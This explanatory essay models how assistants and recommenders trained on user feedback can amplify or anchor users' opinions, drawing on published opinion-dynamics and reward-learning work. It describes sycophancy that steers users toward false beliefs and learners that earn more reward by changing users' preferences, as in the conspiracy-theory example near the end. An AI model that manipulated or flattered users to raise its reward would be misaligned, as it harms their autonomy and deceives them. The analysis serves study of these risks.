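# How training an assistant on user feedback can change its users' preferences, and what bounded-confidence models predict

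## The loop between user feedback and user preferences

An AI assistant that learns from user feedback adjusts its outputs to what its users like, click on and come back to. User feedback is anything users signal about an output, deliberately or not, and a learner is any system that updates its outputs from those signals, including video recommenders and chatbots. People also change their minds in response to what they read, and some of what they read now comes from assistants. A change in a user's preferences that would not have happened without the learner's outputs is an induced preference change, and drift is the accumulation of such changes over repeated rounds of output and feedback. Engineers usually treat learning from feedback as a way to estimate users' preferences more closely with each round of data, but when there is drift, the learner's outputs are changing the preferences it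 is estimating.

Bounded-confidence models describe how people shift one another's opinions when each person responds only to opinions within some distance ε of their own, called the bound of confidence. The two standard versions are the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which everyone moves at once to the average of the opinions within ε of their own, and the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, in which random pairs of people compromise if their opinions are close enough. An assistant would be an unusual member of such a population because it talks to everyone and adjusts to the users who give feedback.

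### Four steps, and what drift needs from each

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether her city should cap rents. On a scale from 0 (no caps at all) to 1 (strict caps everywhere), her opinion, x, is 0.3, and the position the assistant's answers express, m, is 0.7. Over a few weeks she asks several related questions, gives a thumbs-up to the two answers that dwell on how caps discourage building, and leaves the rest unrated. The company trains its next version on her ratings and other people's, and the new version has a position of 0.6. Meanwhile, the assistant's arguments about sitting tenants have moved her opinion to 0.35.

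The loop runs from the assistant's output to its effect on the user, then to her feedback, then to an update of the learner. Drift requires the output to express a position; if the assistant only looks up the legal rent ceiling, the user has nothing to move towards. Her opinion then has to shift, and the shift has to last until the next round. If an argument's effect on her fades within days, x returns to where it was, however often the exchange repeats. Her feedback also has to depend on her opinion. If she likes answers because they are short, her ratings teach the learner to be brief but nothing about rents. Finally, the update has to change m for people whose opinions can still move, and the next round's effect must not undo the last one's. A frozen assistant can still persuade people, possibly for years, but there is no loop because their feedback doesn't change it.

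Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the effect and the update into equations. With x for the user's value and m for the assistant's estimate of it, their rules are:

m(t+1) = m(t) + λ · (x(t) − m(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · (m(t) − x(t)) + other influences

Here λ is the speed at which the assistant's estimate follows the user, and α is the strength of the assistant's pull on her. The other influences are her social contacts, her experience of the world and random variation. With λ = 0.25, α = 0.125 and no other influences, one round reproduces the rent example, with m going from 0.7 to 0.6 and x from 0.3 to 0.35. The equations leave out the feedback. They give the assistant x directly, without the user having to press a button, and much of the practical trouble arises in that missing step.

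### What users signal

Explicit feedback is a verdict the user means to give, such as a like or a rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the learner infers a verdict: a click, time spent, a copied answer, a return the next day. (Usage varies. Some engineers call an emoji reaction implicit because nobody asked for it.)

Neither directly measures a preference. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the user's hidden preference from the act of giving feedback, and treats an observed signal, such as a copied answer, as the result of both. So the chance of a like is roughly the chance that the user approves times the chance that an approving user reacts. The second factor can be tiny. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction,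 and users clearly didn't dislike all the others. These reactions also clustered around emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations, personal writing, and the ends of conversations.

Implicit signals avoid some of this. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) points out that politeness doesn't hide what people do, so a customer who politely gives up still registers as not having bought anything. Behaviour has its own biases, though, and the same paper treats clicks as better evidence of which option a person preferred than of whether they liked it. Chat logs have given mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the content of users' follow-up complaints as well as their polarity, which helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

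### How feedback enters the assistant

User feedback most commonly shapes an assistant through a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge a response. In the standard arrangement, as Anthropic describes it, the assistant writes several responses to one prompt, human reviewers evaluate them, and training pushes the assistant towards what the reviewers preferred. These hired reviewers are mostly not the people whose opinions the assistant may be changing, so changes in users' opinions only weakly affect the feedback used in training.

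The loop is complete once the ratings come from users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million production examples labelled by whether the user had left a heart, then trained the assistant on a mix of predicted helpfulness, safety and hearts. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. In a live test, users left 9.7% more hearts when the assistant was trained with a small weight on them. Tripling the weight raised the increase to 28% but lowered predicted helpfulness, and over-optimised models tended to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

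Another Meta team took a more cautious approach. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) refined social chat characters over 15 generations, with trained annotators supplying the main reward. They kept the models that predict thumbs-up and continued conversation out of direct reinforcement learning, because users tend not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and tend to give one at the goodbye, where flattery is common. The team used those models only to help rank candidate responses for the training set. User behaviour still influenced the project, since the stated goal was engagement and the team tested new versions on live traffic for a week at a time. Releasing whichever version users liked best would still close the loop, even if a company never used likes as a reward.

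The stages between user feedback and an updated model can also take only hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can ship a new version every five hours. Code edits rarely change people's politics, so this is evidence about the speed of the loop and not about drift.

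An assistant with memory can adapt to a user without any training. It stores facts about the user, or carries earlier conversation forward, and answers accordingly. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) argues that the assistant's own inferences about a user stay in the conversation and become premises for its next inferences, so the user's current message constrains the answer less and less. The argument is conceptual and the paper presents no data, but the mechanism is plausible, and anyone who looked only at training runs would miss it.

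These routes produce two kinds of assistant. A shared assistant is one model trained on everyone's pooled feedback, so a single thumbs-up barely changes it, and the position our user sees next month mostly reflects other people's ratings. A personal assistant has a separate model or memory fitted to each user, so her own reactions change it a lot. The equations above describe the personal kind. Commercial chatbots combine the two. ChatGPT, for example, has separate settings for memory and for contributing to model improvement.

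### What the companies acknowledge

OpenAI has been the most specific about how it uses feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an overly agreeable update of GPT-4o, states that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also describes small live tests in which the company checks ratings and usage patterns before release. A few months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback, without saying how. It also says that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Returning is implicit feedback too, and a user whose preferences had moved towards the assistant's would presumably return more.

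OpenAI may train its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down makes the whole conversation available for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For users who opt out, the training data can therefore include only the conversations they chose to rate.

Anthropic uses chats for training if the user allows it. According to its page *Is my data used for model training?*, the company also keeps rated conversations for up to five years, detaches them from the user's ID, and may train on them. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 5. Google (2026) likewise lists reinforcement-learning and human-preference data for Gemini, and its summary for Gemma 4 includes chats with Gemini Apps among the user data it collects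 for training. Most of this wording is permissive or generic. It establishes that user signals can reach training at both companies, but how much weight they carry relative to hired reviewers and written principles is unknown.

### Three explanations for one rising number

Suppose approval of the rent answers rises from 60% to 80%. The company would like this to mean that its assistant now understands people better, but the rise could have other causes. To examine them, let the chance of a like be 1 minus the distance between x and m.

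| What happened | Users' opinions | Assistant's position | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users changed | all at 0.3, then all at 0.5 | stays at 0.7 | 60% to 80% |
| The learner's estimate improved | all stay at 0.3 | 0.7, then 0.5 | 60% to 80% |
| The mix of users changed | half at 0.1 and half at 0.5; then those at 0.1 leave | stays at 0.7 | 60% to 80% |

Approval depends only on the gap between users' opinions and the assistant's. That gap can shrink because the assistant moves toward its users, because users move toward the assistant, or because the users with the widest gaps leave, so higher approval doesn't show which happened. Surveying whoever is using the assistant before and after training would not settle this either. The average opinion could rise from 0.3 to 0.5 because users changed their minds, or only because the sceptics quit.

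The people who use an assistant, and what they use it for, commonly change. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises an OpenAI study in which use moved towards personal matters and the gender balance of the user base changed. The set of outputs that users rate can also change. Cursor reported that a new version of its code-completion model had a 28% higher acceptance rate while making 21% fewer suggestions. If both figures refer to the same amount of typing, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement is real, but it came mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

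*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, shows how hard these effects are to untangle in real data. The researchers classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share of such exchanges rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics could not explain the rise alone, because the rate also rose within those topics. New models came out around June, but the rise was gradual, so they are not a clear explanation either. Users may have grown more willing to disclose vulnerability, or different users may have started rating. The researchers also suggest that as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, so troubling personal conversations could make up more of the rated sample without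 becoming more common. They did not attribute the rise to any single cause, which seems right.

A randomised test makes the groups using the old and new versions alike at the start, but they can become different as users leave. Nie and colleagues, for example, compute engagement depth only over people who were active during the test week, so the average for a version excludes users it drove away. Even without this problem, a difference in approval would not show whether the new version suits people better or has changed their preferences. Finding out requires measuring the same people's opinions over time, outside the assistant, and comparing them with those of people who used an unchanged version or none.

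The comparison group matters because people's answers vary anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked about 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions within two weeks. People contradicted their earlier answers about 6–20% of the time, more often on the harder cases, even though no system was learning from their answers. If a study found that 10% of an assistant's users changed their answers, that alone wouldn't show that the assistant had caused the change.

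### A preference as a number on a line

Writing a preference as a number x makes a lot of mathematics usable, but it assumes that positions on an issue have an order, that a step from 0.2 to 0.3 is as large as one from 0.7 to 0.8, and that the average of two opinions is an opinion somebody could hold. Views on rent control fit these assumptions fairly well, but a choice between rent caps, public building and cash for tenants does not, because the options have no natural order.

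The number x also leaves out the reasons for an opinion. Keswani and colleagues described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list and number of child dependents, and modelled a person's preference as a set of weights on them. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their way of judging had changed, but x might not change at all if their verdicts stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues allow opinions to have several dimensions, which can cover more issues but still leaves out the arguments and how firmly people hold their views. They present such models as a first pass that takes little computation, to be followed by richer simulations, and x is suited to about that much when it represents a value.

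The line gives a clear way to describe where a population ends up. If a hundred people start out spread evenly along it and influence one another until their opinions stop changing, they may finish in a single cluster. That is consensus, wherever on the line the cluster lies, including at one extreme end. Two separate clusters are polarisation, and three or more are fragmentation.

Divergence, unlike polarisation, means that the distance between people or groups grows over time. Two groups that start at 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 and end at 0.2 and 0.8 have diverged, even though there were two groups throughout. A population can also polarise without diverging. If people's preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they are a third of the scale apart on average. If they then gather into two equal groups at 0.25 and 0.75, the population has polarised, but the average distance has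 fallen to a quarter.

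## One user and one learner: amplification and anchoring

A learner can amplify a user's opinion, pushing it further in the direction she already leaned, or anchor it, keeping her near an opinion she would otherwise have left. Anchoring is easy to miss because surveys taken before and after would show little change. The models that produce these two effects are similar, so comparing them shows which assumptions matter.

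### A news recommender that counts clicks

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one reader and a news aggregator that covers a single issue. Say the issue is whether to close a city centre to cars. The reader's opinion x lies between −1 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour), with 0 as neutral. Every article takes one of the two extreme positions, so its position a is either −1 or 1. After each article her opinion becomes

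x(t+1) = p · x0 + q · x(t) + c · a(t)

The three weights add up to 1. The weight p applies to her prejudice, the opinion x0 she started with, which keeps pulling her back. The weight q applies to her memory, the opinion she held just before the article, and c applies to the new content.

She clicks on an article with probability

½ + ½ · x(t) · a(t)

A neutral reader therefore clicks on half of the articles from each side, and a reader at 0.30 clicks on 65% of favourable articles and 35% of hostile ones. The recommender cannot observe x. It first shows one article from each side, in random order, and then tracks the share of each side's articles that the reader has clicked. With probability 1 − ρ it shows the side with the higher share. With probability ρ, the exploration rate, it shows the other side, in case the early clicks were misleading.

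The model assumes that every article shifts the reader's opinion, including those she doesn't click on. Rossi and colleagues argue that a headline is often enough to influence people. The assumption also isolates the effect they want to study. Because the reader absorbs every article she is shown without bias, her taste for agreeable articles can affect her opinion only by changing what the recommender shows her.

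To find where her opinion settles, suppose the favourable side has the better record and keeps it. The average position of her articles is then (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ, and her opinion stops moving, on average, when

x = p · x0 + q · x + c · (1 − 2ρ)

Because the weights add up to 1, moving q · x to the left leaves (p + c) · x there. If the hostile side wins, the content term changes sign. The two possible limits are therefore

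x∞ = (p · x0 ± c · (1 − 2ρ)) / (p + c)

In the paper's main example, p = 0.15, q = 0.70, c = 0.15, ρ = 0.05 and x0 = 0.30, which gives limits of 0.60 and −0.30. A user who starts mildly in favour of the car ban ends up either twice as favourable or mildly opposed. If the aggregator picked articles at random (ρ = 0.5), she would settle at 0.15, halfway between her starting opinion and neutral, because the articles for and against would balance out.

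The recommender gets more clicks either way. In the long run she clicks on about 77% of articles if she ends at 0.60 and about 64% if she ends at −0.30, compared with 50% for random articles. Rossi and colleagues do not separate the gain from learning what she likes from the gain from changing it, but their click formula makes this possible. Had her opinion stayed at 0.30 while the recommender correctly favoured the supportive side, she would have clicked on 63.5% of articles. So half of the rise from 50% to 77% comes from learning what she likes, and half from her coming to like it more. The reader who ends at −0.30 also clicks on exactly 63.5% of articles, so click rates alone can fail to distinguish a recommender that has reversed someone's opinion from one that has served an unchanged reader well.

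### Early luck, and the price of randomness

A reader who leans towards the ban can end up against it because the recommender starts with almost no data. By the click formula, after the first two articles she has clicked only on the hostile one in about 13% of cases and only on the favourable one in about 41%. Otherwise the two sides are tied. In the unlucky cases, the favourable side's record is no clicks from one showing, and 95% of the articles that follow are hostile. Two more of those are enough to take her opinion below zero, and from then on she really does prefer hostile articles. The recommender still tries the favourable side about once in twenty articles, but by now she is less likely to click on it. (An early lead doesn't always last. One of the paper's simulated readers got mostly hostile articles at first and still ended up on the favourable side.)

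Chance can decide the outcome only if the reader's starting opinion is not too strong. The opposing side can keep its lead only if she comes to prefer it, so the lower of the two limits must be below zero. By symmetry, either side can win when x0 lies between −(c/p)(1 − 2ρ) and (c/p)(1 − 2ρ). With the weights above, this range is −0.9 to 0.9, so either side could win for almost any reader. In another of the paper's settings, prejudice has twice the weight of content, and the range shrinks to between −0.45 and 0.45. Simulated readers outside that range nearly always got a recommender that favoured their own side.

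More exploration reduces the effect. For the reader who starts at 0.30, the formulas give these results:

| Exploration rate ρ | If the favourable side wins | If the hostile side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | opinion 0.60, clicks 77% | opinion −0.30, clicks 64% |
| 0.25 | opinion 0.40, clicks 60% | opinion −0.10, clicks 52.5% |
| 0.35 | opinion 0.30, clicks 54.5% | opinion 0, clicks 50% |
| 0.50 (random) | opinion 0.15, clicks 50% | the same |

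As ρ rises, clicks fall because the recommender shows her preferred side less often and she prefers it less strongly. At ρ = 0.35, 65% of the articles she sees are favourable, their average position matches her own opinion, and her opinion stays where it started, but most of the extra clicks are gone. Rossi and colleagues also derived a direct relation between the distortion of her opinion and the clicks gained, which depends only on her weights and her starting opinion, not on ρ. A company can therefore trade clicks against distortion by tuning ρ, but it can't get more clicks for the same distortion.

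None of this requires a learner that plans to change its users, since this one only counts clicks.

### The supply of content

Much of the extremity in these results came from the articles, which were extreme from the start. A reader who moves towards what she reads, and who can read only extreme articles, will tend to become more extreme if one side dominates. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) keeps the same opinion update but lets content take any position. Its recommender repeats whatever has earned the best reaction so far and tries something new at regular intervals. In the paper's example, 5,000 users start spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the available content clusters around 0. After 50 rounds, the loop has pulled most users down towards the content, which is less extreme than many of them were at the start.

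Lanzetti and colleagues also show that the distribution of opinions in a population can stay the same while individual opinions change a great deal. Suppose the recommended positions have the same bell-shaped distribution as users' initial opinions, each user keeps getting the first recommendation she happened to receive, and initial opinions have no lasting influence. Each user then ends up at her own random recommendation, but the overall distribution is the same as at the start, so a poll of the population would not detect the change. The average squared change in opinion is the same as if everyone had swapped opinions with a random stranger.

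*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) uses a model closer to a short-video app, with likes, dislikes, watch time and a preference for content that is going viral. In its simulations, opinions changed little when content was available at many positions. When there were only a few positions, including a neutral one reduced polarisation. Viral content also reduced it. A chatbot can write an answer at any position, so its supply of content is closer to the case with many positions than to a choice between two partisan articles. If these models are right, a chatbot should be less prone to amplify opinions, unless something in its training favours strong answers.

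Users can also limit the drift themselves. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a user whose opinion responds only to content she clicks on and drifts back towards its starting point when she abstains. If she always clicks on the same repeated recommendation, her opinion settles somewhere between it and her initial opinion. If she clicks less and less, her opinion returns to where it began, but she gives up the service. A user who cuts back only after her opinion has moved more than a set distance can stay within that distance and keep some of the benefit. However, she has to notice how far her opinion has moved, which is hard when it changes in small steps.

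### Content that repels

In the models so far, users move towards the content they take in, even when they disagree with it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop that assumption. They represent a user's tastes as an arrow of length one in a space whose dimensions are features of the content, such as film genres, and each item as another such arrow. Her affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if she is indifferent and −1 if they are opposed. After an item b, her preference u changes to

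u + η · (affinity) · b, rescaled to length one

where η sets the size of the step. Content she likes attracts her and content she dislikes repels her, in both cases more strongly the stronger her reaction.

Repeating a single item therefore amplifies the user's first reaction to it. With η = 0.1, a user whose affinity starts at 0.2 reaches 0.81 after 20 showings, and one who starts at −0.2 reaches −0.81. To get high ratings, the learner only has to find something she slightly likes and keep showing it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings then stays below a fixed amount, however long the showings continue. Under this model, a high rating would be weak evidence that the learner had found what originally suited the user.

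Earlier work on the same dynamics found that people who all see the same content end up at two opposite poles. Personalised content need not polarise them this way. If each user gets the item nearest to her own tastes, the users who get the same item converge on it. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse, and it can happen around every item while the population as a whole still looks diverse.

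They then ask whether a learner could leave a user's preferences unchanged. Repeatedly showing her the item closest to her preference fails, because her preference converges on that item. They instead draw at random from several items around her preference, with probabilities chosen so that the pulls away from it cancel on average. If each new item affects her less than the last, her preference stays close to where it began with high probability. The mixture has to fit the user, because evenly balanced content wouldn't hold her preference in place (in the news model it moved the reader from 0.30 to 0.15). The learner also has to infer her initial preference from her reactions to items that are already changing it. Finally, the available items must be varied enough, since no mixture of action films will preserve a preference for documentaries.

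### An assistant that follows its user

Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant whose estimate m follows the user's opinion x at rate λ and pulls on her with strength α, as in the rent example. They call α "alignment strength", reasoning that an assistant that sticks closely to its picture of the user will also influence her more. The assistant doesn't pick from a catalogue or seek clicks.

Consider first a user whom nothing else influences. Tomašev and colleagues do not work out this case, so the calculation that follows is not theirs, but it takes only a few lines from their equations. Written as continuous change, those are

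dx/dt = α · (m − x)

dm/dt = λ · (x − m)

Multiply the first equation by λ and the second by α, then add them. The right-hand sides cancel, so the quantity λx + αm never changes. Meanwhile the gap between x and m shrinks at rate α + λ, so the two settle at a common value, and the conserved quantity determines what it is:

x∞ = m∞ = (λ · x0 + α · m0) / (λ + α)

The user covers a fraction α/(α + λ) of the initial gap. If α = λ, as in the paper's default settings, she moves half the gap and the assistant's estimate moves the other half. In the earlier rent example λ was twice α, so she moves a third of the way, from 0.30 to about 0.43. At that point the assistant's position is also 0.43 and the drift stops. (The same result holds for the round-by-round version.)

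So the user's total drift in this model can't exceed the assistant's initial error, and she never moves past m0. If the assistant's first estimate is perfect, she doesn't move at all. Faster learning reduces her drift because the assistant closes more of the gap between them. A frozen assistant (λ = 0) brings her all the way to its own position, and a shared assistant would do nearly the same.

### When the world moves and the assistant lags

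The paper is mainly about users who have good reason to change. It adds an environment E, the position that would serve the user best under current conditions, and she learns from it at rate w:

dx/dt = α · (m − x) + w · (E − x)

dm/dt = λ · (x − m)

Let E move at a constant speed v. After a while x and m move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The estimate m can move at speed v only if it trails x by v/λ. From there it pulls the user backwards, so she has to fall further behind E before her own learning is strong enough to keep up:

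E − x = v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

With the paper's defaults (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user trails the environment by 40v, twice the 20v without an assistant. At α = 0.5 she trails by 120v. This is anchoring, in which the assistant pulls her toward her own opinion from some time ago.

The distance between user and assistant, v/λ, doesn't depend on α, so a stronger pull leaves the user further behind the world without making the assistant fit her any worse. In the model, she decides whether to use the assistant by how well it fits her, so she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The approval score in the rent example wouldn't show the problem either, because it also depends only on the gap between x and m.

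The paper's central theorem concerns total error, the average of the user's and the assistant's squared distances from E, weighted by how often she acts for herself and how often she delegates. Both distances grow with α, so total error is lowest when α is as close to zero as possible. The proof is correct, but the assumptions come close to guaranteeing the result. The assistant has only a delayed copy of the user's own opinion, so listening or delegating to it can only increase the error. A real assistant might tell her how the world had changed. The paper also considers an assistant through which the user learns about the world, but that assistant makes her information less accurate. If half of what she learns about E really reflects m, her lag at the default settings rises from 40v to 90v.

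The theorem also assumes that E is the right place to go. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor could protect people when norms shift in a harmful direction, for instance towards weaker human rights, and that their model can't distinguish such a shift from healthy change.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy enters the same model as a number s between 0 and 1 that hides the mismatch between user and assistant. The chance that she uses the assistant is

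exp(−γ · (1 − s) · (x − m)²)

where γ is her sensitivity to a mismatch. With γ = 5, a gap of 0.5 would cut her use to 29%, but at s = 0.8 it would still be 78%. She would go on delegating to an assistant that no longer represents her. Her opinion would follow the same path as before, though, because in the basic equations the pull α does not depend on how much she uses the assistant. That is a gap in the model, since a user who walks away from an assistant presumably escapes its influence.

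Sycophancy can also mean agreeing with whatever the user has just said, which amplifies her opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is undecided on a factual question and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. She assumes the chatbot is impartial, but a fully sycophantic one answers each message with the claim, true or false, that best supports the opinion she has just expressed. In half of the simulated conversations with it, she became at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds, which almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The first opinion she happened to express determined which answer she came to believe, much as the first clicks can for the news reader. A chatbot that made up claims at random did less damage than one that made them up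 to suit her opinions, so the feedback from her opinions mattered as well as the falsehoods. Allowing the chatbot only true claims, or warning the user about sycophancy, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Sudden changes, and an assistant that lets go

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated jumps in the environment, using populations of 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant, and opinions with 60 dimensions. After a jump of 0.8, they counted the steps until users' average wellbeing, as defined in the model, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with a stronger pull, and was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

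In a further run with a jump of 1.5, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using its assistants. The paper presents this as lock-in, a state in which the learner holds users to earlier opinions. But the run lasted only 150 steps, with the jump at step 30. Under the model's equations, every user eventually converges to the new environment if it stays fixed, whatever the value of α. With the default λ and w, the slowest-shrinking part of the remaining distance falls to about a third every 20 steps without an assistant, every 46 steps at α = 0.1 and every 128 steps at α = 0.5. The α = 0.5 population may therefore only have been slow to recover. A long delay can still do harm, especially if the environment jumps again before people have adjusted, but the equations don't support a claim of permanent lock-in.

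The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which α falls while the user is far from E and recovers once she has caught up. In the simulation, lowering α alone was not enough, because the estimate m stayed near the old position and pulled the user part of the way back when α recovered. Raising λ at the same time largely prevented this. In practice, the assistant would need to know how far the user is from the position that suits her best. Nobody can measure that distance directly, so the paper suggests looking for proxies. Keeping λ high all the time would avoid the need to know it. As λ grows, the user's lag under steady drift falls towards v/w, the lag she would have without an assistant. However, the paper warns that very rapid updating might make the system oscillate.

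### Many users with personal assistants

The users in these simulations also influence one another, each moving towards the average of her neighbours. This influence is linear, so a neighbour's pull grows in proportion to her distance from the user, however far apart they are. In a bounded-confidence model, a neighbour further away than ε would have no pull.

Tomašev and colleagues analyse groups that live in different, unchanging environments. Each assistant's estimate eventually matches its user and stops pulling on the user, so α has no effect on the final state. That state depends on how strong social influence is relative to learning from one's own surroundings. If two groups have best positions of 1 and −1 and the two forces are equally strong, the formula gives final positions of 1/3 and −1/3. As social influence grows, both groups approach 0, which suits neither. Tomašev and colleagues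 call this normative mode collapse, but personal assistants don't cause it.

Assistants can produce a similar collapse if developers pull all of them towards one fixed set of values. The estimates then never quite match the users' preferences, so the pull never vanishes. With α = λ = 0.1 and a pull towards neutral values as strong as λ, the same two groups would end at 0.5 and −0.5 without any social influence.

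Anchoring can also slow the environment if institutions follow the average opinion. If they adjust to it as fast as people learn from their surroundings, the environment moves half as fast as it would under outside forces alone when assistants exert no pull, a third as fast at α = 0.1, and a seventh as fast at α = 0.5.

Whether separate clusters survive in such a population depends heavily on who influences whom. Linear influence keeps drawing connected groups together, so only differences in their environments keep them apart. The paper defines a bounded-confidence version but does not simulate it. Its closest simulation uses a network in which users reconnect every ten steps to the ten people closest to them in opinion. Under this rule, ten groups that blended into one cloud in a random network formed distinct clusters.

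### What decides between amplification and anchoring

The news reader and the assistant's user both move towards the output they receive, so the direction of drift depends on where that output lies. The reader becomes more extreme because the winning side's articles are more extreme than her own opinion. If the user's preferences are changing, the assistant slows the change because its estimate reflects her earlier preferences.

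A small change to the news model puts both possibilities into one equation. Suppose that an assistant replaces the articles, and its answers take a position k times the reader's current opinion. At k = 1 it mirrors her, and above 1 it overstates her view. Putting a = k · x into the opinion update gives

x∞ = p · x0 / (p + c · (1 − k))

With the earlier weights and x0 = 0.30, her opinion ends at 0.30 if the assistant mirrors it. If the assistant answers at half strength (k = 0.5), her opinion moderates to 0.20. At k = 1.5 it ends at 0.60, the same value it reached with the click-counting recommender's partisan articles, and from k = 2 upwards it reaches the end of the scale.

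The k that a learner reaches depends on which answers users reward. If approval is highest for an answer that matches the user's own position, as in the rent example, learning leads towards k = 1. Under the news model's click formula, however, a reader anywhere above 0 is most likely to click on an article at 1, so a learner that could write its own articles would learn to overstate. Experiments can measure whether people's approval peaks at their own opinion or beyond it. The speed of learning also matters, because an assistant that aims for k = 1 but learns slowly will match an opinion the user has already left, and if she is changing her mind for other reasons, it will anchor her.

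## When changing the user earns the learner more reward

The news recommender in the last section gets extra clicks from changing its reader's opinion, but it would pick articles by the same rule if her opinion were fixed, so the drift is a side effect. With other learners, training reinforces the drift. Some responses shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, those responses earn more reward, and training makes them more frequent. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the learner having a concept of persuasion.

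In the last section, an assistant that learned faster caused less drift, because it closed more of the gap itself. But when optimisation selects for drift, better optimisation should cause more of it.

### Looking further ahead

We can see where the extra reward comes from in the news model. Suppose early luck and a run of hostile articles have moved the reader who started at 0.30 to −0.35, and that more hostile articles would keep her there. A recommender that maximises the chance of the next click shows her another hostile article, which she clicks on 67.5% of the time.

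Now suppose the recommender maximises total clicks over a longer run. If it switches to favourable articles, she clicks on the first with a probability of only 32.5% and on the second with 47.5%. But each article moves her, and she heads towards 0.65, where she would click on 82.5%. The early losses add up to about two-thirds of a click, and by the eleventh article the switch has paid for itself. (Rossi and colleagues didn't study such a recommender, but these figures follow from their formulas.)

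A learner's horizon is the number of rounds over which it adds up its reward. With a horizon of eleven articles or more, this recommender earns more reward by changing the reader's opinion than by leaving it unchanged. The change happens to bring her closer to her original opinion, so selected drift needn't be harmful. But it also takes her well past that opinion, because a reader with stronger views is easier to please.

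A recommender with a horizon of one optimizes only for the immediate click, so it gains nothing from changing her preferences. Its recommendations can still change them, which is how she reached −0.35.

### Rewards that depend on who is judging

Reinforcement learning usually describes a learner's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The learner observes a state, takes an action, moves to a new state with some probability and receives a reward, and it looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total. The function that assigns rewards never changes, which is a problem if the rewards stand for a person's preferences and those can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore define a Dynamic Reward MDP, which consists of

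- a set of states, S
- a set of cognitive states, Θ, each covering whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, A
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world
- a separate reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ in Θ

The same action can now receive different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. The definition doesn't specify which θ to use, and until a developer decides, the learner has no definite objective to maximise.

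In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob values the exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. We can set the value of doing nothing to 0.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward. If it exposes him in every one of H rounds, the total is

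−100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100 · (H − 2)

This is negative for one round, zero for two and positive for three or more. Over ten rounds the system earns 800 by keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist and nothing by leaving him alone. His objection lowers the reward only in the round when he still holds it, while his approval raises it in every later round. So real-time reward favours influence whenever the reward from the user's later approval exceeds the reward lost in changing him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

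We can't tell from the rewards alone that something has gone wrong. Someone who hates practising the piano and comes to love it could have the same rewards as Bob, and most people would approve of a teacher who kept her practising.

### Holding the target still

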